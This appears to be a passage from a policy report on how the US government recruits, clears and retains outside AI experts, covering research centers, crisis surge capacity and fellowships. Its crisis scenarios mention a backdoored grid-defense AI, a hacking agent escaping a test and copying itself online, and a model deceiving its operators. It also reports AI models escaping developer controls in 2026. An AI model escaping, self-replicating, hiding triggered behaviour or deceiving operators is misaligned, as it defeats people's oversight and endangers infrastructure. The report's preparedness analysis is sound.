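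MITRE lost work in the same period. In April 2025, it announced 442 layoffs in Virginia after the administration canceled more than $28 million of its contracts. That month, its contract to run the main public catalog of software flaws came within a day of lapsing before the government extended it. An ordinary company can replace a lost federal customer more easily than a federally funded center can, because the rules that make a center trustworthy also limit where it can find new business.

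Two reviews in 2026 reached different conclusions about how much the Pentagon's laboratories and research centers needed to change. In March the Ronald Reagan Institute recommended that the Pentagon audit them for work that companies could do instead, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the institute's report, accepted that "you always need independent experts" and that private investors probably wouldn't fund a 20-year project. The Pentagon's own review found no case for merging or closing institutions and called for fixing how money and decisions reach them, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. The reviewers visited three of the department's ten FFRDCs and drew on more than 200 written submissions. The department was judging its own system,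 but its evidence was broader than anything the institute has made public.

### Who checks the centers?

The officials who order a center's work also grade it. GAO found in 2022 that sponsors rated each defense center every year and reviewed it at least every five years, partly to justify renewing its contract without competition. The Defense Department had awarded all 11 current contracts that way. The Pentagon's research office, which oversees the program, was not guaranteed to see the yearly ratings. Its officials said they got the technical results but met resistance when they asked for other details, such as spending on individual projects. Without those details, the office might not notice that two centers were building the same AI test.

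The department agreed to require sponsors to submit performance information every year, but in May 2026 Gallo still listed that requirement among the changes Congress could order. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a panel of executives, proposed that independent experts review each center every seven to ten years. Independent reviews would help reduce bias, since a sponsor may give high marks to a center whose conclusions it likes, but the interval is far too long for AI.

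Competition for the contracts is another possible check. The Energy Department has tried it and reported in 2009 that each contest took about 18 months of staff time and cost a bidder $3 million to $5 million. In most cases the new contractors did no better overall than the old ones. When a new contractor team took over Los Alamos in 2018 after safety failures, the University of California was part of both the outgoing and incoming teams. Having outside engineers review a sample of a center's AI work each year would cost much less and probably catch more problems.

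### Advice that creates more work

A center that helps write the requirements for an AI system can't compete to build it. But it can recommend more analysis, a longer test or a more complicated design, and the sponsor may well give it the extra work. The ban on competing with industry doesn't cover a center's parent organization. MITRE runs six centers for different agencies, and together they spent about $2.4 billion in federal research money in fiscal 2024. If one center persuades its sponsor to adopt a testing standard, the others may be well placed to help their own sponsors apply it.

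The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, argued in 2012 that companies could do systems engineering at least as well as the centers. Its members would get that work, so they have the same conflict of interest they complain about. The Defense Business Board agreed that companies could provide most of the technical services, but saw good reasons to keep using the centers for work that required access to confidential company data or freedom from conflicts of interest.

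GAO reported in 2019 that all five defense study centers had conflict-of-interest policies that met the rules, but an audit of policies can't show whether a particular recommendation was padded. The staffing ceiling may be better protection, because a center that already has more Pentagon requests than it can accept has little reason to invent new ones. It has more reason to invent work that the ceiling doesn't cover.

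### RAND's donors and the Biden order

RAND also takes money from philanthropists, mainly for work outside its federally funded centers. In 2023 it received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that also paid for Horizon's fellows. That is about a tenth of what RAND's three defense centers spent in fiscal 2024. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House until 2022.

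The order required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share safety test results. Critics said these requirements reflected the donor's preoccupation with catastrophic risks and could benefit the largest AI companies, which can afford to comply. RAND confirmed its staff had been involved and defended this as part of its normal job of getting research to policymakers.

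This is better evidence of influence than most of the centers' defense work provides, because it connects RAND's staff to the text of a specific order. The White House might have required some reporting anyway, since it had already negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the leading companies that July. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

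The conflict of interest is harder to judge. A donor that pays for research on catastrophic risks will get more experts on catastrophic risks, and those experts will be available when an official calls. That doesn't mean the donor dictated their advice, and officials were free to ignore it. The rules on FFRDCs are of little help because they are meant to keep a center independent of contractors and don't settle what its parent may do with gifts. RAND discloses who paid for its published reports. A draft paragraph that a researcher sends to the White House usually has no such disclosure, but the White House could require one.

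### Can the centers get frontier researchers and models?

Many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to the centers, which is one reason the government created them. They still can't match what the leading AI companies pay. At the rate in its prospectus, Anthropic spends about $1.3 million a year per employee, around three times the $430,000 estimated above for a staff year at a center, which includes overhead. The centers can offer access to secret data, unusual problems and a steadier career, which will attract some good people but probably few who are training the newest models. The centers don't appear to publish how many researchers they have hired from AI companies or lost to them.

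Hiring is also slow. The Pentagon's 2026 review found that a backlog of security clearances and a difficult hiring process were holding back defense research, according to *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds* (Peck, 2026). The military's own laboratories had the worst losses, about 14% of their workforce, partly because of a federal hiring freeze, according to DefenseScoop. The freeze didn't stop the centers from replacing people who left, because the centers' staff aren't federal employees.

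Computing power limits these centers less in testing AI models than in training them. Lincoln Laboratory announced a new AI supercomputer with more than 600 specialized processors in 2025, and MITRE has built a smaller one that federal agencies can use. Machines of that size can run and adapt downloadable models, but they are far too small to train a rival to the leading systems. To work with the leading systems, a center needs a company's cooperation. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, where scientists from Livermore and Sandia could also use it.

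That access can disappear for reasons unrelated to research. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's models removed from its systems and networks within 180 days, Defense One reported. Defense One didn't mention the research centers, but a center that tests models on a Pentagon network would have trouble comparing Anthropic's models with their replacements. The department could protect this work by exempting testing from such bans. It could also require suppliers in its AI contracts to give the centers each new version of a model, along with records of its failures in the company's own tests, before anyone in the field starts using it.

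## Could outside experts arrive in time for an AI crisis?

An outside expert who needs a new government appointment and a Top Secret clearance would probably wait about seven months for a first classified briefing. Someone who already has a clearance and a standing arrangement with the agency could be briefed within days. The government therefore has to choose most of its crisis advisers before it knows what the crisis will be.

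The most detailed study of this problem is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. Surge capacity is the ability to bring in many outside experts within days or weeks.

### Seven imagined crises

For the study, researchers asked AI security specialists which crises the government might face. The researchers kept scenarios that were plausible within two to five years, that the federal government would be responsible for handling, and in which AI experts could add a lot to the existing emergency response. Other experts then reviewed the scenarios over several rounds.

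Two of the seven scenarios are military. In one, a company's model works out secret details of American satellite coverage from public sources. In the other, a Pentagon warning system raises false alarms and skips the human checks on them. Two more involve computer networks. In one, an enemy hides a backdoor in the AI that defends the power grid. In the other, an intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet. In the last three, hackers steal and publish a model that is good at biological design, an attacker uses a model to make a new pathogen, and an AI agent designs a poison and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

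The power grid case shows why ordinary IT staff might not be enough. Operators suspect that the AI is ignoring certain attacks, but switching it off would weaken the grid's defenses during a foreign war. Outside experts would study the system's logs, analyze the model's internals to find what triggers the hidden behavior, and check whether other infrastructure has the same flaw. They would also design a way for people to override the system while it keeps running.

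The scenarios are useful for working out which skills the government would need, but not how often it would need them, because the authors gave no probabilities and deliberately chose crises in which AI experts would help.

### Where the experts work

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed current and former officials and outside specialists and searched public records to map the experts. The government's leading team for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had just over 20 staff in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI corps in 2024, but some soon left. The National Security Agency may have many more experts, but their number is secret.

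The leading AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. Universities and nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, have smaller groups. Staff at federally funded research centers are probably the easiest to call on because many already have clearances, but there are too few of them to handle a large crisis alone. People who know both AI and biology, or both AI and cybersecurity, are very rare. Specialists in separate fields can learn to work together, but that usually takes longer than a crisis lasts.

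Even within the government, nobody keeps a full list of AI security experts with clearances, according to officials interviewed for the study. Its first recommendation is that each agency make one. That would cost little, but the Defense Department has struggled for years to count its own AI workforce.

Employers may also be reluctant to release experts. A company will want to keep its best people during an AI emergency, especially if its own model caused it. Universities can lend researchers under IPA assignments, which companies can't use, but may end those assignments at any time. One expert said academics can find it hard to get leave for government work even in normal times.

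### Why does fast hiring take months?

The study's best-known finding is that even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. The evidence for that estimate is weaker than it appears. The estimate comes from the Partnership for Public Service's guidance on IPA assignments, which require an agreement with the home institution. The Partnership thought Schedule A hiring probably takes about as long, and the study has no measured average for experts and consultants. Still, the estimate doesn't seem too pessimistic, since Tech Force uses Schedule A and only 10 of its recruits had started work five months after its launch.

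Under section 3109 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, agencies can appoint experts and consultants from any employer, including an AI company. Agencies can call them in as needed for an unlimited number of years, and those who give up government pay can keep drawing a company salary. But they may not do regular employees' work, fill in for missing staff, supervise federal employees, or make final policy decisions. An agency with five model testers could probably hire an outsider to advise on a strange new failure, but not to serve as a sixth tester. Agencies have to check each job against these limits, and a rush of appointments could overwhelm the few officials who do the checking.

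Schedule A has fewer restrictions on the work but stricter limits on time. Its category for a "critical hiring need" seems suited to emergencies, and by one estimate an agency might be able to use it within days or a couple of weeks. But the appointment lasts 30 days and can be extended only once, for another 30. An expert tracing a backdoor in the power grid would have to leave that appointment after two months, even if the work wasn't finished. Another category lets university faculty serve up to 130 working days a year. OPM could create a new category for AI crises without waiting for Congress, though it couldn't lift pay limits set by law.

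Neither route removes conflicts of interest. The engineer who knows a failing model best may well work for the company that built it, and section 208 would bar that engineer from the investigation unless they received a waiver. Agencies could draft waivers in advance, but they wouldn't know which company's model would fail.

### How long does a clearance take?

An applicant for a security clearance first needs an agency to sponsor them, then fills out a detailed questionnaire. Investigators check the answers and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people such as relatives, colleagues and neighbors. An adjudicator then decides whether the person is an acceptable risk. Access to the most sensitive intelligence requires a further approval.

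The government publishes several measures of how long this takes, and they aren't directly comparable.

| Measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, October to December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| The same measure for contractors' employees only | 156 days | 227 days |
| Newer averages that include the slowest cases | 176 days for investigation and decision | 243 days |

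The first row comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, an official progress report, and the second from ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site. The newer averages, also reported by ClearanceJobs, are 97 days for a Top Secret investigation and 126 days for the decision that follows.

Investigations for Top Secret clearances have sped up, to an average of 57 days by the end of March 2026, again counting only the fastest 90%, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*. That was the best result in more than a decade. The surge study suggested paying for more investigators, but given these figures, adding adjudicators might now help more.

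Vetting could take longer than reported. GAO found in December 2025 that 86% of the vetting time statistics it analyzed were inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a recruiting firm's blog. A second post, *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, says the errors made the process look faster than it was.

An interim clearance, which agencies grant after a first look at the paperwork, can save several months. But O'Brien and colleagues heard that some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work. An expert with a full clearance who moves to another agency may also wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept it, even when it is at a higher level than the new job requires.

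Many experts can't get a security clearance. Noncitizens, who earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, aren't eligible, though agencies can sometimes give them limited access. Past drug use rules out others. Some agencies tolerate almost none, while others overlook use from several years earlier. A researcher who has legally used marijuana in California might therefore pass at one agency and fail at another, or not bother to apply.

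### One engineer, three routes

Suppose the backdoor in the power grid is real, an agency wants help from an American engineer who studies such backdoors at an AI company, and the first useful briefing is Top Secret. How soon the engineer can attend depends mostly on what happened before the crisis.

| Step | New appointment | Existing reserve commission | Existing contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging the work | About two weeks if the agency hurries | A few days for duty orders | Days if the contract allows new tasks; otherwise weeks, or up to two months for a new order |
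| Checking for conflicts | Ethics officials review the engineer's shares and employer | Military lawyers review the task | The agency checks the contractor's interests |
| Clearance | About 205 days | None, if it is current | None, if it is current and the agency accepts it |
| Badge and computer accounts | A few weeks, during the wait for the clearance | Days | Days |
| First classified briefing | About day 220 | In the first or second week | In the first week, or as late as the third month |

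These estimates are rough, particularly for the reservist, because the armed forces don't appear to have published how quickly they could call up a technical expert for this kind of work. If a Secret briefing were enough, the newly appointed engineer could attend at about day 106. An interim clearance could bring either date forward by months.

The two faster routes work only if the right engineer signed up beforehand. The Army still needs about six months to commission anyone new. An engineer brought in through a contract must already work for a company that the agency uses, in a part of the company whose staff have clearances.

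Clearing people in advance costs little. The Defense Department pays $6,240 for a Top Secret investigation, according to the second recruiting post, so investigating 200 experts would cost about $1.2 million. It is harder to persuade 200 good experts to spend time on an emergency that may never happen.

### Four proposals for being ready

O'Brien and colleagues want a National AI Reserve Corps, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs, get clearances in advance, and train with the agencies they might help. Former officials warned the authors that civilian reserves easily become confused about who is in charge, so the study suggests exercises perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside big AI conferences. The study doesn't settle which agency should run the corps. The Department of Homeland Security has the most relevant emergency powers, but several researchers at leading AI companies said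 they would be less willing to join a program it ran.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence first proposed a part-time reserve, the National Reserve Digital Corps, in 2020, a year before its final report. Federal News Network reported that members would work 38 days a year, split between two days a month and two weeks each summer, and that the White House budget office would manage them. They would stay out of projects that conflicted with their regular jobs. This schedule suits planned projects better than emergencies, but a reservist who had spent two years helping an agency would already know its staff and systems when a crisis came.

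*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, proposed a Tech Force Reserve. Its members would serve up to 130 days a year as special government employees. Mahmood suggested that Congress give the Pentagon $100 million for a pilot, to cover pay and clearances. At the top daily rate of about $630 for outside experts, that would cover roughly 1,100 people for the full 130 days, before any spending on equipment or training, so money would be unlikely to limit the pilot. The defense secretary could also start a smaller pilot without Congress.

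Standby contracts require the least new law. An agency signs contracts with several companies before a crisis and orders help when it needs it, or keeps individual experts on retainer and pays only for the hours they work. The disaster agency FEMA already buys supplies and services this way. Setting up such a contract usually takes several months or more, so an agency that waits for the crisis loses most of the benefit. In an emergency, the agency can skip the usual full competition, but the contractor's staff still need clearances.

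| Proposal | Legal basis | Known cost | Main objection | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Reserve Corps | A new law, or a new Schedule A category | No figure given | Employers may not release people in a crisis | None apparent |
| National Reserve Digital Corps | A new law | Agencies pay for members' time; up to $50,000 each for study or student loans | Built for scheduled projects | Introduced in the House in 2021, but not law when the commission closed that October |
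| Tech Force Reserve | Existing rules for special government employees | $100 million for a Pentagon pilot | Members would keep jobs at companies affected by their advice | None apparent |
| Standby contracts | Existing procurement law | Depends on the hours worked | The agency needs its own experts to check the contractor | None needed |

Contractors are the easiest outside experts to get, because their staff don't fall under section 208 and can keep their shares. But the rules forbid contractors to direct federal employees or make the government's decisions, and require the agency to have enough expertise to question their advice. An agency that hires a contractor because it has no AI experts can't easily meet that requirement. Only a few companies understand the newest models well, so there may also be little competition for these contracts.

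A reserve of special government employees would avoid some of these problems, and its members could train together, but it would take longer to build. The White House doesn't appear to have announced any members of the reserve it ordered in June 2026. An agency worried about a crisis in the next year could sign standby contracts now, mainly with nonprofits and research centers that don't sell AI models, and move the best people into a reserve later.

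On September 19, 2026, President Trump announced another possible source of experts: "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did [the] Space Force" (quoted in Klippenstein's *Trump Announces New “AI Force”*, 2026). The White House didn't immediately say whether it would be military or civilian, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump to Form ‘AI Force’* (2026). Trump offered few details about its mission, authority or place in the government, as Graham (2026) noted in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?* Space Force became a military branch through an act of Congress, so an AI branch would need one too. Until the White House says more, nobody can count on the AI Force to provide experts.

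### Transportation Command in the Iran war

The best recent example of technical experts arriving quickly is from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, its leaders put data scientists and engineers on the floor of its operations center for the first time. These experts built about 33 applications in the first two weeks, according to Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026).

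Officers brought the experts a problem, and the experts had 24 hours to produce a first working version of a tool to address it. The command's political adviser, for example, was struggling to read all the incoming State Department cables. The team built a tool that picked out and summarized cables that might affect the command's work, such as those about restrictions on flying over a country. Another tool summarized the past day's movements and delays for the commander in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said four or five people used to spend hours on the same job.

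These experts were insiders from the command's own analysis and engineering center, though they had worked in a different building before the war. They probably already had clearances, since they started as soon as the war did and built the tools in the Maven Smart System, which holds classified intelligence. Some may have been contractors. The command didn't have to recruit or investigate anyone, and people in its analysis center already knew the software.

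The case therefore supports giving people security clearances and computer accounts in advance, but it doesn't show that a civilian reserve would work. The task was also easier than most of the study's seven crises. Building a dashboard on familiar software is simpler than finding out why an unfamiliar model is deceiving its operators. Samuelson was describing his own team's success, and he said only that some of the tools were still in use. He didn't say how often the summaries were wrong, which matters if a commander relies on a summary instead of five analysts.

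Reserve planners could still copy the seating arrangement, which let the operators show the engineers a problem on the screens instead of describing it in an email, and reject a bad tool the next day. An outside expert who waited in a separate office for written questions during a crisis would lose much of the time that an early clearance had saved.

### Who advised the government after AI models broke free?

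The AI models that escaped their developers' controls in the summer of 2026 resembled the escaping hacking agent in the study's scenario, but they belonged to companies rather than an intelligence agency. Tucker reported that the White House sought help from AI companies with its secret safety measures.

Going straight to the companies was probably the fastest option. They had the models, the records of what had happened and the people who understood both, and their staff could give advice without a government appointment. But a developer with federal contracts to protect has an interest in how the government explains its model's escape. Even a few university or nonprofit researchers with clearances could have checked what the companies said. No public evidence shows that the White House consulted any, but it may have, since the measures are secret.

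## Do the experts stay, and what is left when they go?

Many outside experts leave government within a few years, and some channels depend on their leaving. Retention can mean that an expert stays in the same post or takes another public job, or that the agency keeps the expert's knowledge. Programs mainly publish figures on where people go, because knowledge is much harder to measure.

Research centers aim to keep engineers for years, though they don't appear to publish how many AI researchers they lose. Fellowships last a year or two, so their organizers hope that fellows will find permanent public jobs. TechCongress, for example, wanted to prove the value of technical knowledge so that Congress would "bring it in-house". Visitors from companies and universities normally return to their employers, and reservists and board members keep their outside jobs while they serve. For these groups,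 an agency should ask what its staff learned from the experts rather than how many experts stayed.

### How many fellows stay in government?

Of these programs, Presidential Innovation Fellows, which has placed experienced technologists in federal agencies since 2012, has the most data. This program and similar ones define "staying" very differently.

| Program | Year of count | How many stayed | What counts as staying | Who counted |
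|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 2018 | About 46 of 122 (38%) | An agency hired the fellow directly | The program |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 2020 | 53%, with no total given | A government role after the fellowship | The program |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows, 2012–2019 | Undated | 20% | Still in government two jobs later | An outside researcher |
| TechCongress | 2025 | 35 of 130 (27%) | A full-time job on a congressional staff | The program |
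| TechCongress | Undated | "Over two-thirds" | A public-sector job | The program |
| US Digital Corps, 2022 class | 2024 | 95% of those who finished | A plan to stay in the civil service | The program |
| Horizon | 2026 | "A large majority" | A career in policy or public service | The program |
| AAAS | 2026 | "Many" | Work in "the policy arena" | The program |

Ben Willman, then the acting director of Presidential Innovation Fellows, gave the 2018 count to FedScoop. The 53% is from the program's *2020 Impact Report*, which doesn't give the total used to calculate it. The program had brought in more than 190 people by then, 62 of whom were still fellows, so 53% could mean about 100 people, or about 68 if the program left out current fellows. The program's *PIF Fellows Reflect On Experiences* (2025) gives the share as "over 50%", but that figure also counts people who left government and later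 came back.

Sarah Schacht, an independent researcher, got a much lower figure, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. She found that 76 of 438 fellows (17%) from Presidential Innovation Fellows, Code for America and FUSE Corps were still in government two jobs after their fellowship. Her count and the program's could both be right, because a fellow who joined an agency in 2015 might have moved to a company by 2019. She relied on self-reported data, LinkedIn and other public sources, and couldn't trace a "surprising number" of former fellows online.

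TechCongress's lower figure, from its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), covers only jobs in Congress. Of the five fellows who took such jobs in 2025, three now work on export controls or defense technology. The higher figure appears in a TechCongress job advertisement and would also include fellows who went to agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service counts careers in "policy", which could mean a think tank, so its "large majority" may include people who never worked in government again. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) gives no retention rate, although the program has more than 4,000 alumni and could produce a useful one.

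The Digital Corps figure comes from *Expanding STEM Talent in the Federal Workforce* (2024), a letter from PCAST, the president's science advisers. It is the highest figure but the least informative, because it is based on what fellows planned to do in 2024, a few months before a new administration began cutting federal jobs.

### Missing answers and willing applicants

A retention rate also depends on how the program counts alumni who don't reply to its survey. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that TechCongress surveyed all 130 of its fellows, that 90 replied, and that 60 of those worked in the public sector. It could truthfully report that 67% of respondents had stayed. The rate for all fellows would be 46% if the 40 who didn't reply had all left, and 77% if they had all stayed. The true rate would probably be nearer the low end, since alumni who have moved to a company have less reason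 to answer a survey about public service.

Even a perfect count of the fellows who stay in government wouldn't show what a fellowship achieved, because people who apply for one already want to work there. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) therefore compared fellows with finalists for the same programs who had not taken part. Its data covered 2,141 people in four American programs. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job, and a smaller gap lasted for at least eight years after the fellowship began.

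That is good evidence that fellowships keep people in government. But 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point, so a program can't be credited with every alumnus who stays. None of the four programs was designed for AI experts, who can earn more elsewhere and may leave sooner.

### The departures of 2025

In April 2025 all 14 members of the Defense Digital Service, the team behind Hack the Pentagon, were leaving. Eleven had accepted a government offer to keep paying them for a time if they resigned, according to a Politico report summarized by Newsmax (2025). The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE* blamed a conflict with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. The director, Jennifer Hay, described something closer to neglect than conflict. She said her staff had expected to help DOGE automate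 the Pentagon and adopt AI, and had stayed on because "we thought we were going to be called in".

The Pentagon planned to give the team's work to its central AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, which was also losing people. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported in May 2025 that officials responsible for analytics, acquisition and command systems had left, and that the office wouldn't disclose how many employees had taken the resignation offers. The office also abolished its technology directorate, and DefenseScoop couldn't establish where the employees went (*Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*). Douglas Matty, who became the office's chief in April, left in December to work on missile defense (DefenseScoop, 2025).

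By February 2026, the team that oversees the responsible use of AI had still filled only three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In November, an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior jobs in the office were empty and that Army Col. Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven Smart System.

These reports can't be combined into a turnover rate because the Defense Department still can't say exactly who belongs to its AI workforce. GAO also found that the department had no plan to review the effects of its civilian job cuts, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

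Civilian agencies lost experienced technologists too. In February 2025 more than 20 resigned from DOGE, saying they wouldn't help "dismantle critical public services", according to WHYY's *Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE*. They had held senior jobs at technology companies before joining the US Digital Service, a White House technology team that DOGE absorbed, Fortune (2025) reported. In March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a software team that former Presidential Innovation Fellows had helped found in 2014, and laid off its staff. As of early 2026, the US Digital Corps had no class more recent than the 70 fellows of 2024, according to LawAI.

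All this came soon after the government's "AI talent surge", a hiring drive that President Biden ordered in October 2023. Agencies hired more than 150 people in its first five months, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), and LawAI puts the first-year total at around 250. The drive was also open to lawyers, recruiters and product managers, so the number of new AI engineers was smaller. One hiring rule allowed only temporary appointments of up to four years, so some of these people would have left by 2028 anyway. Both totals count only hires, so they don't show how many people remained after the cuts.

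### Did anyone replace them?

Most of the new technologists have come through fixed-term appointments. Tech Force had about 500 people at work by November 2026, roughly twice as many as the talent surge hired in its first year. The government may therefore have replaced the surge's recruits in number, even if all of them had left.

The new recruits probably haven't replaced the experience that was lost. Most Tech Force recruits are earlier in their careers than the Digital Service staff who resigned. OPM's totals don't show how many recruits took over work from people who had left. War Force is too small to replace the IT staff who left the Pentagon.

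### Why do technologists leave?

Pay is the usual explanation, and it surely matters for engineers who could return to a leading AI company, but it can't fully explain the resignations of 2025, because the people who resigned had already accepted government salaries. Their work had changed, and so had the people directing it. In 2017, when the presidency also changed party, Sarah Brooks, the first chief design officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, left work she told FedScoop was the most satisfying she had ever done.

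Politics doesn't explain every departure either. Air Force acquisition leaders said many of their experienced staff had reached retirement age, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Major Acquisition Programs Have Lost ‘Substantial’ Talent, Leaders Say*. One thought the resignation offer had probably added to the losses.

Poor tools are another likely reason experts leave. In the Executive Office of the President's survey of 161 employees at 36 agencies, about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI, and about half said there was no clear process for requesting these. The survey covered people still in government, so it doesn't show that anyone left for this reason, but engineers hired to test models have less reason to stay if they can't run tests.

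Some fellows may want to stay but run out of time. One of Schacht's theories is that they start looking for a permanent government job too late, because they don't know to begin six to eight months before the fellowship ends. In a one-year fellowship, that is between the fourth and sixth month, when a fellow may still be learning the job. Slow security clearances make this worse for anyone hoping to move from a civilian agency to the Pentagon.

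In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, Congress told the Department of Defense to commission a study of how to attract and retain technical experts, including what incentives would make them stay. The department's *Mechanisms for Attracting and Retaining High Quality Talent* (2024) attached a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that treated retention as "out of scope". The department still told Congress that it needed no new program because it already had enough ways to recruit and keep people. The study does not support the claim about keeping people. One of the study's two main recommendations was that the department develop strategies for managing its research talent, because it had no overall strategy for recruitment and retention.

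### Keeping what they learned

An expert's work can continue after the expert leaves if somebody else takes it over. Kaeli Yuen, a Presidential Innovation Fellow at the Department of Veterans Affairs, started a software platform that helps doctors make clinical decisions, then went back to the private sector for several years. By her own account, she returned to find that the department's permanent staff had done the hard work of expanding it to every VA medical center. If nobody else understands a fellow's prototype, it probably won't be developed further after the fellow leaves.

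The simplest way to prevent this is to overlap postings. If a Tech Force engineer spent the last month of a two-year term working beside a successor, the overlap would cost roughly $12,500 to $17,000 in pay. The successor could learn which data are unreliable and which official has to approve a change, things that people seldom write down.

Some knowledge should be written down, especially test results. A useful record would give the model version, the test, the failures, and the agency's reason for accepting or rejecting the system. When the supplier updates the model, a new engineer could repeat the test instead of inventing another. GAO found that the Defense Department wasn't systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, which suggests that such records are often missing.

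People still have to apply written guidance. The Pentagon has had a plan for responsible AI since 2022, but in October 2026 GAO was still recommending that the AI office deal with its shortage of staff for that work.

Agencies can also make it easier for people to stay. The Digital Corps fellowship was designed to end in a permanent federal job, which probably helps explain why so many fellows planned to remain. War Force recruits have no such right. LawAI suggested that the president let Tech Force alumni apply for permanent posts without competing against the public, as Peace Corps volunteers can. Alumni would be eligible for up to three years after they finish, so someone could spend two years at an AI company and return with newer knowledge. The change would need only an executive order, and agencies could still reject weak candidates.

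A stricter approach is to require a period of service. The government's CyberCorps program pays for up to three years of cybersecurity education, and graduates then owe a period of government work that depends on the length of the scholarship. This suits students better than experienced engineers, who don't need a scholarship and may refuse an offer that commits them to stay. The obligation also binds only the employee, so the agency can still abolish the job.

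### Is turnover useful when knowledge ages quickly?

The president's science advisers argued in 2024 that the government must constantly refresh its technical expertise. The argument is strong in AI because an engineer who left a leading laboratory in 2023 has no direct experience of how it trains its current models. Regular newcomers bring recent experience that a permanent employee would struggle to get inside an agency.

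But much of what an expert learns in government stays useful for a long time, such as why a dataset has gaps or how a supplier behaved when its last product failed. It also takes time to learn. Jeff Meisel, who spent his fellowship at the Census Bureau, told FedScoop that after 12 months he felt he had "only scratched the surface". If a fellow needs most of a year to learn how an agency works, a one-year posting wastes much of the up-to-date expertise that justified it.

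The Defense Digital Service is a fair test of rotation. Its engineers served for about two years each, so the team would have turned over about five times in its ten years. After Hack the Pentagon in 2016, it still built tools for the withdrawal from Afghanistan, aid to Ukraine and drone detection, so regular turnover evidently didn't stop it from doing useful work. The team collapsed when everybody left at about the same time, leaving nobody to teach the next group.

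Experts who rotate out of government also take knowledge with them. Schacht found that about 20% of the fellows she studied became government vendors within two years, and she recommended a waiting period before they could do so. Former fellows may well sell better software because they know what an agency needs, but the agency then has to pay for knowledge it helped them gain.

Tech Force could repeat the Digital Service's collapse on a larger scale. About 440 of its 500 recruits started work between June and November 2026, so their two-year terms will end in the same months of 2028, just before a new president takes office. If agencies extended some of those terms by one year and others by two, and began hiring successors in early 2028, most teams would still have someone who knew the systems when the new administration arrived.
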